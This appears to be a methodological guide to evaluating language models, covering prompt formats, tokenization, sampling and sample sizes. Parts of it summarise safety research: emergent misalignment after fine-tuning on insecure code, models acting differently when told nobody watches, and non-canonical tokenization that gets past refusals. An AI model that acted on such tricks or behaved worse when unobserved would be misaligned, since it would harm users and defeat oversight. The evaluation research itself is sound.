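Some base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no separate chat training, can answer questions without a template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 mathematics questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply tried to answer or merely continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with a suitable template, while Qwen2.5 models answered every question without one.

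They then ran two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks, with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Format | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples before the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

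DeepSeek's R1 template describes in plain text a conversation in which an assistant thinks between tags and then answers. The larger model scored zero on the MATH500 benchmark with this template, compared with 69 percent when given the question alone. The template cannot have removed the model's mathematical ability, and a zero like this may come from replies that never give an answer in the expected form as well as from wrong working. The larger model's published score of 0.2 on AIME 2024 with the question alone seems to be an error, because the reported average of 38.2 requires a score of 20.0.

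Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained the base models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the bare question the familiar format. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also reports that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions, and attributes this to synthetic data in their pretraining. Reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40 percent from any of three formats. That is a gain of 32 points over the R1 template but only 7 over the bare question, so claims about the benefit of reinforcement learning depend on the choice of baseline.

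### Comparing a base model with its chat version

Researchers compare a base model with its chat version to find out what chat training added or removed, such as knowledge, refusals or political opinions. They have to choose a prompt format for each model, and every choice favors one of the two.

Using the chat template for both models favors the chat version, because the base model may never have seen the markers and its vocabulary may not even contain them. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* includes a function that copies a template to another model and can enlarge that model's table of token vectors to fit new markers, but the new vectors have no learned meaning until trained. Bare text favors the base model, because the chat version learned to answer and to refuse in the chat format. Worked examples help a base model recognize the task, but they also give it information that the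 chat version lacks, and Liu and colleagues found that Qwen did worse with them than with no help.

Suppose the chat version of the larger Qwen model scored 45 percent on the five benchmarks. Chat training would then seem to have added 45 points if the base model was tested with the R1 template, 21 with worked examples, 18.5 with Qwen's template and 7 with the bare question.

The right format depends on the claim. To compare the best that each model can do, researchers should give each model its own best format, chosen on separate items so that the choice does not benefit from chance results on the test. To measure how training changed the response to a given input, they should give both models the same string, and test at least a bare version and a templated version. If the difference between the models changes sign from one version to the other, training and format interact, and no single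 number describes the effect of chat training.

A base model may also respond to "Answer yes or no" by writing another survey question, which is neither compliance nor refusal. The comparison then covers only the items the base model happened to answer, and the format determines which items those are.

### Testing a fine-tuned model in another format

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) usually puts every example in one format, and the new behavior can then depend on that format. Lyu and colleagues showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on grade-school mathematics problems that contained nothing harmful. They paired each of five training templates with each of five test templates, trained three models for each training template, and had GPT-4 rate the replies to the 400 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of fully harmful replies for some combinations.

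| Test format | Before fine-tuning | After training in plain text | After training in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 11.75 | 40.08 | 34.08 |
| Chat markers | 2.75 | 7.83 | 11.00 |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

For the model trained in plain text, a researcher could therefore report that harmless fine-tuning raised harmful replies to 40 percent or left them below 1 percent, depending only on the test format. Using the safety prompt in both training and testing gave 18 percent, far more than adding it only at test time. In this case, matching the training and test formats, which is usually recommended for the best performance, was less safe than using different ones.

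Research on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow bad task, has since found a similar dependence in larger models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompts had features of the coding context, such as a request to answer in a code-like template.

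Dubiński and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can seem aligned without a system prompt but often give misaligned answers with a particular one. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each at temperature 1. Without a system prompt, at most 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training data. With a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates were 22 and 31 percent when insecure code made up only 20 percent of the data.

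Ordinary GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this test, so the Python format alone does not produce them. Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning teaches a general tendency toward misaligned answers and another tied to features of the training examples, and that harmless data mostly removes the general one. The remaining effect can be small. After the insecure-code version of GPT-4o was trained further on 10,000 harmless examples, it gave misaligned answers in the Python format 0.41 percent of the time, or roughly ten times in 2,400.

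The format also changed the conclusion drawn from a published control experiment. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code, but in conversations where users asked for it for teaching purposes, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result for GPT-4.1 with the standard questions. When they wrapped the questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent, so the finding does not hold for every model.

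Even a bland system prompt can affect results. In another experiment, every training example included the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to try to stop the bad behavior from spreading to other contexts. The resulting GPT-4.1 models still gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although ordinary GPT-4.1 did not. A template's default system message could therefore change the measured rate of misaligned answers for a fine-tuned model without affecting the control.

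Some later evaluations vary the format deliberately. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses each of the eight questions both in free form and in a template. It also checks whether an answer falls outside the subject of the fine-tuning data, so that bad financial advice from a model trained on bad financial advice does not count as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) instead varied the format of the training prompts without changing their content, and found that this alone could have a large effect on how well the data induced misalignment.

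*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies still use the original evaluation, and warns that its rates depend on its small set of questions, the grader and the score thresholds. A result of zero on those questions supports a claim only about the format in which they were asked. To extend the claim, a researcher can ask the same questions in the format of the training data, and give the original model the same prompts to check that the format is not misleading the grader.

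## Checking how text is split into tokens

The model receives the formatted string only as a list of token IDs, so two strings that look almost the same to a reader can be quite different inputs.

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Before model training begins, a program builds the vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, and a plain English letter takes one byte. The program then finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in the sample, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

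Suppose the whole sample consists of " yes" five times, " yet" three times and " eyes" once. Each word keeps the space before it, as is usual.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "y" and "e" | 9 | "ye" |
| 2 | space and "ye" | 8 | " ye" |
| 3 | " ye" and "s" | 5 | " yes" |
| 4 | " ye" and "t" | 3 | " yet" |

To encode new text, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and applies the merges in the same order. It turns " yes" into one token and "yes" without the space into two, "ye" and "s". "Yes" stays as three letters, because no merge contains a capital Y. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of this fixed procedure the canonical tokenization. The sequence " ye", "s" also decodes to " yes", but the tokenizer never produces it.

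Language model vocabularies usually contain " yes", "yes" and "Yes" as three single tokens with unrelated ID numbers and separate probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 30 percent to "Yes" and 3 percent to "yes", a script that looks up only "yes" reports 3 percent agreement.

### A space at the end of the prompt

In the toy sample, a space is a separate token only in " eyes", where the next token is always "e". If a prompt ends in a space, a model trained on this sample would therefore continue with "e" and almost never write "yes".

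Real models have a milder form of the same problem. After "Answer:", the usual next token is " yes", with its space included. If the prompt ends in "Answer: ", the model has to produce "yes" after a separate space. That sequence is rare in its training data because the tokenizer would have merged the two. Some of the probability moves to tokens that often follow a separate space, such as digits in some vocabularies. Moving the space from the end of the prompt to the start of each answer option fixes this.

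This fault affects chat models less, because the template puts the same tokens before every reply. It still affects base models, prompts built from worked examples, and prefills such as "Answer: " on open models that accept them.

### Answer options and numbers

Answer options can differ in token count. Suppose a survey item offers "agree", which is one token, and "disagree", which the tokenizer splits into "dis" and "agree". The model gives "agree" a probability of 0.45 and "dis" 0.5, and after "dis" it gives "agree" 0.8. A script that compares only first tokens picks "disagree", by 0.5 to 0.45. A script that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens gets 0.4 for "disagree" and picks "agree". With length normalization, which averages the log probability over the tokens, the script picks "disagree" again. Comparisons of personal names have the same problem, because common names are often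 one token and rarer names several. Lettered options such as A and B avoid it.

Some tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. For example, 9876543 + 1234567 becomes 987|654|3 + 123|456|7, and the answer, 11111110, becomes 111|111|10. The first group of the answer then covers different decimal places from the first groups of the addends. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 9,876,543, makes the groups line up.

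Singh and Strouse showed in 2024 that adding commas to the numbers made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much better at addition. The errors without commas followed regular patterns, and the gap in accuracy between numbers with and without commas was smaller in larger models. Letting the model rewrite the numbers before adding them also recovered much of the lost accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic on large numbers in models that had not been trained on such groups.

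The way a tokenizer splits numbers has mostly stopped being a problem for arithmetic. Qwen's tokenizers give each digit its own token, although Llama 3's still groups up to three digits together. Reasoning models can also write out a sum digit by digit. The split still matters when an experiment turns reasoning off to measure what a model can do in a single step. A difference between two model families on such a test may come from how their tokenizers split digits.

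### Tokens that the model barely learned

After the fourth merge, the token " ye" no longer occurs in the toy sample, because every instance is now part of " yes" or " yet". It stays in the vocabulary, but a model trained on the sample would learn almost nothing about it. Such under-trained tokens can make a model produce unrelated or garbled text, so researchers call them glitch tokens.

A mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model has the same effect. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) compared models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same dataset used to build the tokenizer, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo v1.7 7B, which used the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178.

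Land and Bartolo looked for candidates by examining each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. In many models, the embeddings of unused tokens shrink toward zero during training or stay close to their small starting values. They tested the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens with repetitive prompts that make the model very likely to output a normal token, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 percent. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary.

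Newer models still have glitch tokens. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". GPT-5's weights are secret, but it shares a tokenizer with the open gpt-oss models, so Finke could look for odd tokens in their embeddings. Many of the strange tokens had unusually large embeddings, so a search for small embeddings would have missed them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) flags 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss-120b, or 4.88 percent of its vocabulary, using only the model's weights. These are only candidates for glitch tokens, because they include reserved entries with no text as well as Chinese gambling spam.

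Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. At least one of the three tasks failed for 17.17 percent of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86 percent in Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model. A model can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise understands, so these rates do not mean that the problem has grown since 2024. In a more worrying example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but it correctly described an icon library when the name had a space in the middle. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

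Few test items in ordinary English contain a glitch token. The risk is higher with usernames, code identifiers, scraped web text and less common languages. Experiments that hide a trigger phrase or password in the prompt are also at risk, because researchers often choose rare strings for these. If the model behaves oddly only when the trigger is present, the cause may be an under-trained token rather than the hidden behavior under study.

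On an open model, a researcher can check whether a token is causing odd behavior by replacing it with smaller tokens that spell the same text. If the behavior disappears, the token probably caused it. Tang and colleagues repaired 85 percent of glitch tokens across ten models this way, choosing the replacements separately for each token.

### Text that comes back as different tokens

A model can generate a sequence of tokens that its tokenizer would never produce. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Hel" and then "lo". The saved text is "Hello", which the tokenizer encodes as a single token. If a script later computes the log probability of the saved text, it scores that single token instead of the two the model generated, and the result can be far from the log probability of the original two.

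Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely, depends on these probabilities. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, written with the developers of the training system Agent Lightning, describes three causes of error. First, agent software usually receives text from the inference engine, and the training program converts that text back into tokens. A word that the model generated as "H" and "AVING" may become "HAV" and "ING", so training adjusts the probabilities of the wrong tokens. Second, a program may parse a tool call and write it out again with different spacing, or correct a mistake in it. Third, the two programs may use different chat templates. vLLM links this drift to unstable training.

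Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much a training update changes when the same text is split into different tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition and computed an update from a batch of replies. They then split about one token in 25 into two smaller tokens and computed the update again. This shifted the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with a different one. The shifts also tended to point in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over a training run.

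Re-encoding in practice changes far fewer tokens than that. Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded replies from four models. This changed 4 to 5 percent of Qwen2.5-0.5B's replies to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and at most 0.39 percent of replies in every other setting. It affected at most 0.08 percent of all tokens in any setting. Even with a tenth of the tokens split, the effect on accuracy after training was uncertain. The models trained on the original tokens did better in 14 of 18 pairs, by an average of 1.6 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8.

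Re-encoding is a larger risk when it also changes the text. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases in which a parsed tool call is written out again, and the text changed in all nine. They also constructed six in which a chat template is reapplied, and the text changed in four. Experiments on agents routinely do both, even without any training.

Both kinds of drift still occur in 2026, but researchers can now avoid them on open models. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM returns the original token IDs if the request sets `return_token_ids` to true. Newer training systems, such as the one in *ProRL Agent* (2026), pass the IDs along unchanged and encode only new messages.

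A non-canonical split can also change whether a model refuses. Dong and Qin cite 2025 work by Geh and colleagues in which a model refused an unsafe request under the canonical tokenization but could answer it under a non-canonical one. A harness can create such splits by accident if it encodes parts of a prompt separately and joins the IDs. Models mostly handle these splits well, but less so the further the split is from the canonical one.

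### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into more pieces makes each piece easier to predict and lowers the perplexity, even if the model predicts the text no better. The number of bytes in the text does not depend on the tokenizer, so researchers convert perplexity to bits per byte:

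bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

Suppose model A splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, which is 3 bits per token, 750 bits in total and 0.75 bits per byte. Model B splits it into 325 tokens and has a perplexity of 5.2, which is 2.38 bits per token, 773 bits in total and 0.773 bits per byte. Model B has the lower perplexity but predicts the passage slightly worse. The comparison is valid only if both models receive the same passage and preceding text.

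The same text can also have different token counts in successive versions of one model. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, puts the new count at roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times the old one, depending on the content. Anthropic's *Pricing* now gives an increase of approximately 30 percent for Claude 4.7 and later models. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, measured an increase above the announced range for one system prompt, from 5,039 tokens on Opus 4.6 to 7,335 on Opus 4.7, a ratio of 1.46.

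If the same text takes 1.3 times as many tokens, a limit of 1,000 tokens allows only as much text as 769 tokens did before. A reply that took 900 tokens on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would need about 1,170 on Sonnet 5, so the limit would cut it off. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns of this and notes that the million-token context window also holds less text.

In a refusal experiment, the limit would mostly cut off long, helpful answers and leave short refusals whole. If the grader then counted unfinished answers as failures to comply, the newer model would look more cautious than it is. A study that measured reply length in tokens would find a 30 percent increase even if both models wrote the same words. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same tokenizer as Fable 5, so researchers can compare their token counts directly.

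### A short inspection

1. When printing the tokens to check the template, make the spaces visible too. For Claude models, use the endpoint in Anthropic's *Token counting* to count a prompt with and without a phrase, which shows roughly how many tokens the phrase adds.
2. Check that text for the model to continue does not end in a space.
3. Encode each answer option together with the prompt, because the split can change at the boundary. Look for options with different token counts or the same first token.
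4. Ask the model to repeat every unusual name, trigger or identifier in the test items. If it can't, replace the string or analyze those items separately.
5. Save the original token IDs where the engine returns them. Decode and re-encode a sample of replies, and count how many change in their tokens and how many in their text.
6. After a change of model version, recount twenty old prompts and replies before reusing any token limit. Compare reply lengths in characters or bytes.

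## Setting temperature and the number of samples

After tokenization come the sampling settings, which determine how the software picks each new token from the model's logits. The most important is temperature, T, which divides each logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have these probabilities:

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
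|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is 7.4 times as likely as the other at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times at 1 and 1.6 times at 2. Logits can't be divided by a temperature of zero, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

Temperature acts on every token, so its effects build up over a long reply. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of derailing the text, 39 percent of 500-token replies will contain at least one such token.

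### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k and top-p, described earlier, keep a fixed number of tokens and at least a fixed share of the probability. Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's:

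pᵢ ≥ p_base × p_max

Applied to the three tokens above, the methods keep different numbers of them:

| Temperature | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, p_base = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The table is for software that applies the temperature before truncating. If the software truncates first, min-p removes the third token at temperature 1, and raising the temperature to 2 then gives the other two tokens probabilities of 62 and 38 percent. The third token's probability is therefore zero instead of 19 percent, although the reported settings would be "temperature 2, min-p 0.2" for both runs.

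Truncation is risky in safety experiments because it can remove a rare behavior entirely. Suppose the refusal item opens with "No" 96 percent of the time, "I" 3 percent and "Yes" 1 percent. Top-p of 0.95 leaves only "No", so compliance will never appear, however many samples are drawn. Researchers measuring rare behavior should turn truncation off explicitly, because some inference engines load default truncation settings from the model's files when a request omits them.

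### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produces better and more varied text than other sampling methods, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K at temperature 1.5, the open model Mistral 7B scored 18.4 percent with min-p and 0.7 percent with top-p. At temperature 0.7, it scored 35.2 percent with min-p and 36.1 percent with top-p. On GPQA, the larger question set from which GPQA-Diamond comes, min-p scored 26.3 percent at temperature 2 and top-p scored 6.5 percent. But guessing on these four-option questions would score 25 percent, so min-p probably kept the replies readable enough to contain an answer but did not make the answers better than guesses.

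*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed the evidence for min-p. The original paper had left out the third of its human ratings that covered sampling with temperature alone. In the setting meant to produce diverse text, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, but in only 1 after a correction for multiple tests. In one evaluation, the original paper also tested about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for temperature alone.

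Trying more settings raises the best score even if none of them helps. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the best of ten equally good settings will score 1.5 points too high on average. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore ran small open models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures and gave each sampling method the same number of attempts. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other methods, although it scored higher for 2 of 12 models under one prompt format.

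The two sides disagree partly about what to hold fixed. Nguyen and colleagues compare methods at the same temperature because users often choose one and keep it. Their results favor min-p for someone who has to sample at temperature 2. Someone who can choose the temperature would do better to lower it, and the choice of method then matters little. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the broader conclusion, that all methods perform about equally after equal tuning, needs more research.

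### What greedy decoding estimates

Greedy decoding produces a single reply, which may not be typical of what the model writes. Suppose the model's replies to the refusal item open with "No" 40 percent of the time and with "Yes", "Sure" or "Certainly" 20 percent each. Under greedy decoding the model refuses every time, although it complies in 60 percent of samples. The greedy reply may not even be the most probable complete reply, because a slightly less likely first token can lead to a much more probable continuation.

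Nor does greedy decoding measure the rate of a behavior. If a model complies with a request 1 percent of the time, the greedy reply will probably be a refusal. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows a behavior in 1 percent of its responses, 100 samples have a 63 percent chance of including it at least once, so more than a third of such experiments would miss it. Finding no cases in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

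*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. It took one greedy reply and 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for each request, and used a grader to find the harmful replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
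|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

How models rank can depend on the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, but less safe beyond that.

Grader errors matter far more over 10,000 draws than over one. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63 percent of requests even if every reply were harmless. Only 17.9 percent of requests had a flagged reply from Olmo, so the false-alarm rate on its replies is at most about one in 50,000, but the rate could be higher for models that refuse in a different style. I would trust the large gaps between models more than the exact percentages, and would read the flagged replies for any request that has only one or two of them.

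Greedy decoding can also hide a difference between two conditions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compares prompts stating that a safety team is auditing the model with prompts stating that nobody is watching. The difference in harmful output is often much larger among rare replies than in the most likely reply. A model could therefore seem unaffected by oversight under greedy decoding but still produce more harmful replies under sampling when the prompt states that nobody is watching.

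### Estimating rare behavior with fewer samples

A researcher needs about 30,000 samples of one prompt to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behavior. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 20 percent of the altered model's replies are harmful and their average weight is 1/2,000, the estimated rate for the original model is 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000.

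The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests to models that don't reason first. It can also underestimate the risk if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harmful reply that the original produces.

Trying several wordings of a request can reveal differences that sampling one wording many times would miss. When Angell and colleagues rewrote each request 25 times without trying to break the model, the probability of harm sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewrite.

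Deployment brings many different prompts, most of them outside any test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability pᵢ that each prompt elicits the behavior. If each of n prompts receives one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

If each of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. So the risk depends heavily on the worst prompts, which a small test set probably doesn't contain. Jones and colleagues found that −log p, where p is the worst prompt's probability of failure, falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Ten times as many prompts halved the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000.

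They fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely, but too rough to certify a model as safe. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and because they rely on ten values, they are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set.

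### Standard errors and sample sizes

For n independent replies to one item, the standard error of a measured rate p is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 100 replies and a rate of 33 percent, the interval is plus or minus 9 points. The approximation fails for rare events. One harmful reply in 100 gives an interval from −1 to 3 percent, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that can't go below zero, runs from 0.2 to 5.4 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars tend to be too narrow for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

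| Aim, for one item | Independent replies needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a rate near 33% to within 5 points | 340 |
| See a 1% behavior at least once, with 95% probability | 299 |
| See a 0.1% behavior at least once, with 95% probability | 2,995 |
| Distinguish rates of 1% and 2%, with 80% power at the 5% level | About 2,300 per condition |

In an experiment with many items, researchers have to divide their budget between items and repeats. Repeats reduce the variation within items but not the variation between them (see the first section). In Miller's example, the items' average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between items is 1/12, and the average variance within items is 1/6. Compared with one reply per item, two replies reduce the total variance by a third, four by half, and an unlimited number by only two thirds.

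In this example, 1,000 items with one reply each give a standard error of 1.6 points, while 100 items with ten replies each give 3.2 points. A researcher who treats the ten replies to each item as independent will report 1.6 points for the second design, half the true standard error. If the question concerns only those 100 items, the variation between items does not contribute to the error, and the standard error is 1.3 points.

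Treating related items as independent also makes standard errors too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases, and cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. Comparing two conditions item by item can reduce the variance of the difference between them. In another of Miller's examples, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces that variance by a third.

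### Why lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise

Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation within items but can increase the variance between them. Miller argues against it using an example of true-or-false items whose probabilities of a correct answer at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every item above one half always scores 1 and every item below always scores 0, so the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance at temperature 1 with one reply per item is also 1/4, so the researcher gains nothing and can no longer reduce the noise by sampling more replies per item.

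Changing the temperature can also shift the average score. If the model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average score is 67 percent at temperature 1 and 75 percent at temperature 0. Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone and either taking more samples or, if the answer is a single token, using that token's probability directly.

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, gave the opposite advice. They asked six models questions about compass directions up to 30 times, and found that temperature 0 with a fixed seed usually made the average score repeatable after no more than three runs. But switching to those settings also moved GPT-3.5's score on the larger test from 0.55 to 0.59. A repeatable score for one configuration is useful for checking whether a harness still works. Miller, however, wants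 to know how the model performs at the temperature people use, which a repeatable score at another temperature doesn't show.

Running models at temperature 0 is still common. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), for example, ran every model this way to avoid "sampling variance". Even at temperature 0, a model can give different replies to the same prompt, for reasons a later section explains.

### Repetition loops in reasoning models

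Greedy decoding can also make a reasoning model repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on AIME problems and counted a reply as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76 percent of replies, and the 32-billion-weight version looped in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent, while QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4 percent.

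One of their explanations can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose that in the training data the next step is a useful one 70 percent of the time and a restatement of an earlier fact 30 percent of the time. A small model that can't distinguish the useful step from four other possible steps splits the 70 percent evenly, giving each of the five 14 percent. Restating the fact, at 30 percent, is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it repeatedly. Sampling at temperature 1 would pick one of the five steps 70 percent of the time.

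Loops are more common on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of its replies to hard problems and 13 percent of those to easy ones. A test of dangerous capability under greedy decoding could therefore underestimate a model most on hard tasks, which matter most. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Pipis and colleagues call a higher temperature a stopgap because, although it mostly stops the loops, the weaker models still write much longer replies than the models they learned from.

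### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often sampling changes whether a model refuses a request. Larsen gave four open models 876 harmful requests at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each temperature, and so collected 20 replies per request from each model. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A request counted as flipping if its 20 replies did not all have the same label.

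| Model | Requests that flipped | Replies that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 92.5% |

Random sampling is only one cause of the flips in safety decisions that these figures count. The 20 replies come from four temperatures, so some flips reflect a change in the distribution. For Llama 3.1 8B, 23.6 percent of requests flipped between seeds at temperature 1, and 5.1 percent flipped even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference.

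The three-way labels add flips between refusal and partial help. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate was 24.9 percent with three labels, 17.8 percent when partial help counted as compliance and 11.4 percent when it counted as refusal.

Some flips come from the grader alone. Larsen looked for requests whose five replies at temperature 0 were exactly the same. The grader gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and to 9 of 154 for Qwen2.5 7B. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore grading errors. There may be more, because this check can't detect inconsistent grading of replies that differ by a few words.

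Llama 3.1 8B complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0 percent of replies. Larsen suspects that this is because more of its replies were incoherent, not because the model became more careful. The grader had no label for incoherent text, so the data can't show whether this is right. An experiment on temperature and refusal needs such a label, because without one a high temperature may appear to make the model safer.

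Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because the majority label from three samples matched the majority label from all 20 for 95 percent of requests. Three samples suit assigning one label per request but are too few for measuring risk, since a request that the model complies with 30 percent of the time will be refused three times in a row 34 percent of the time.

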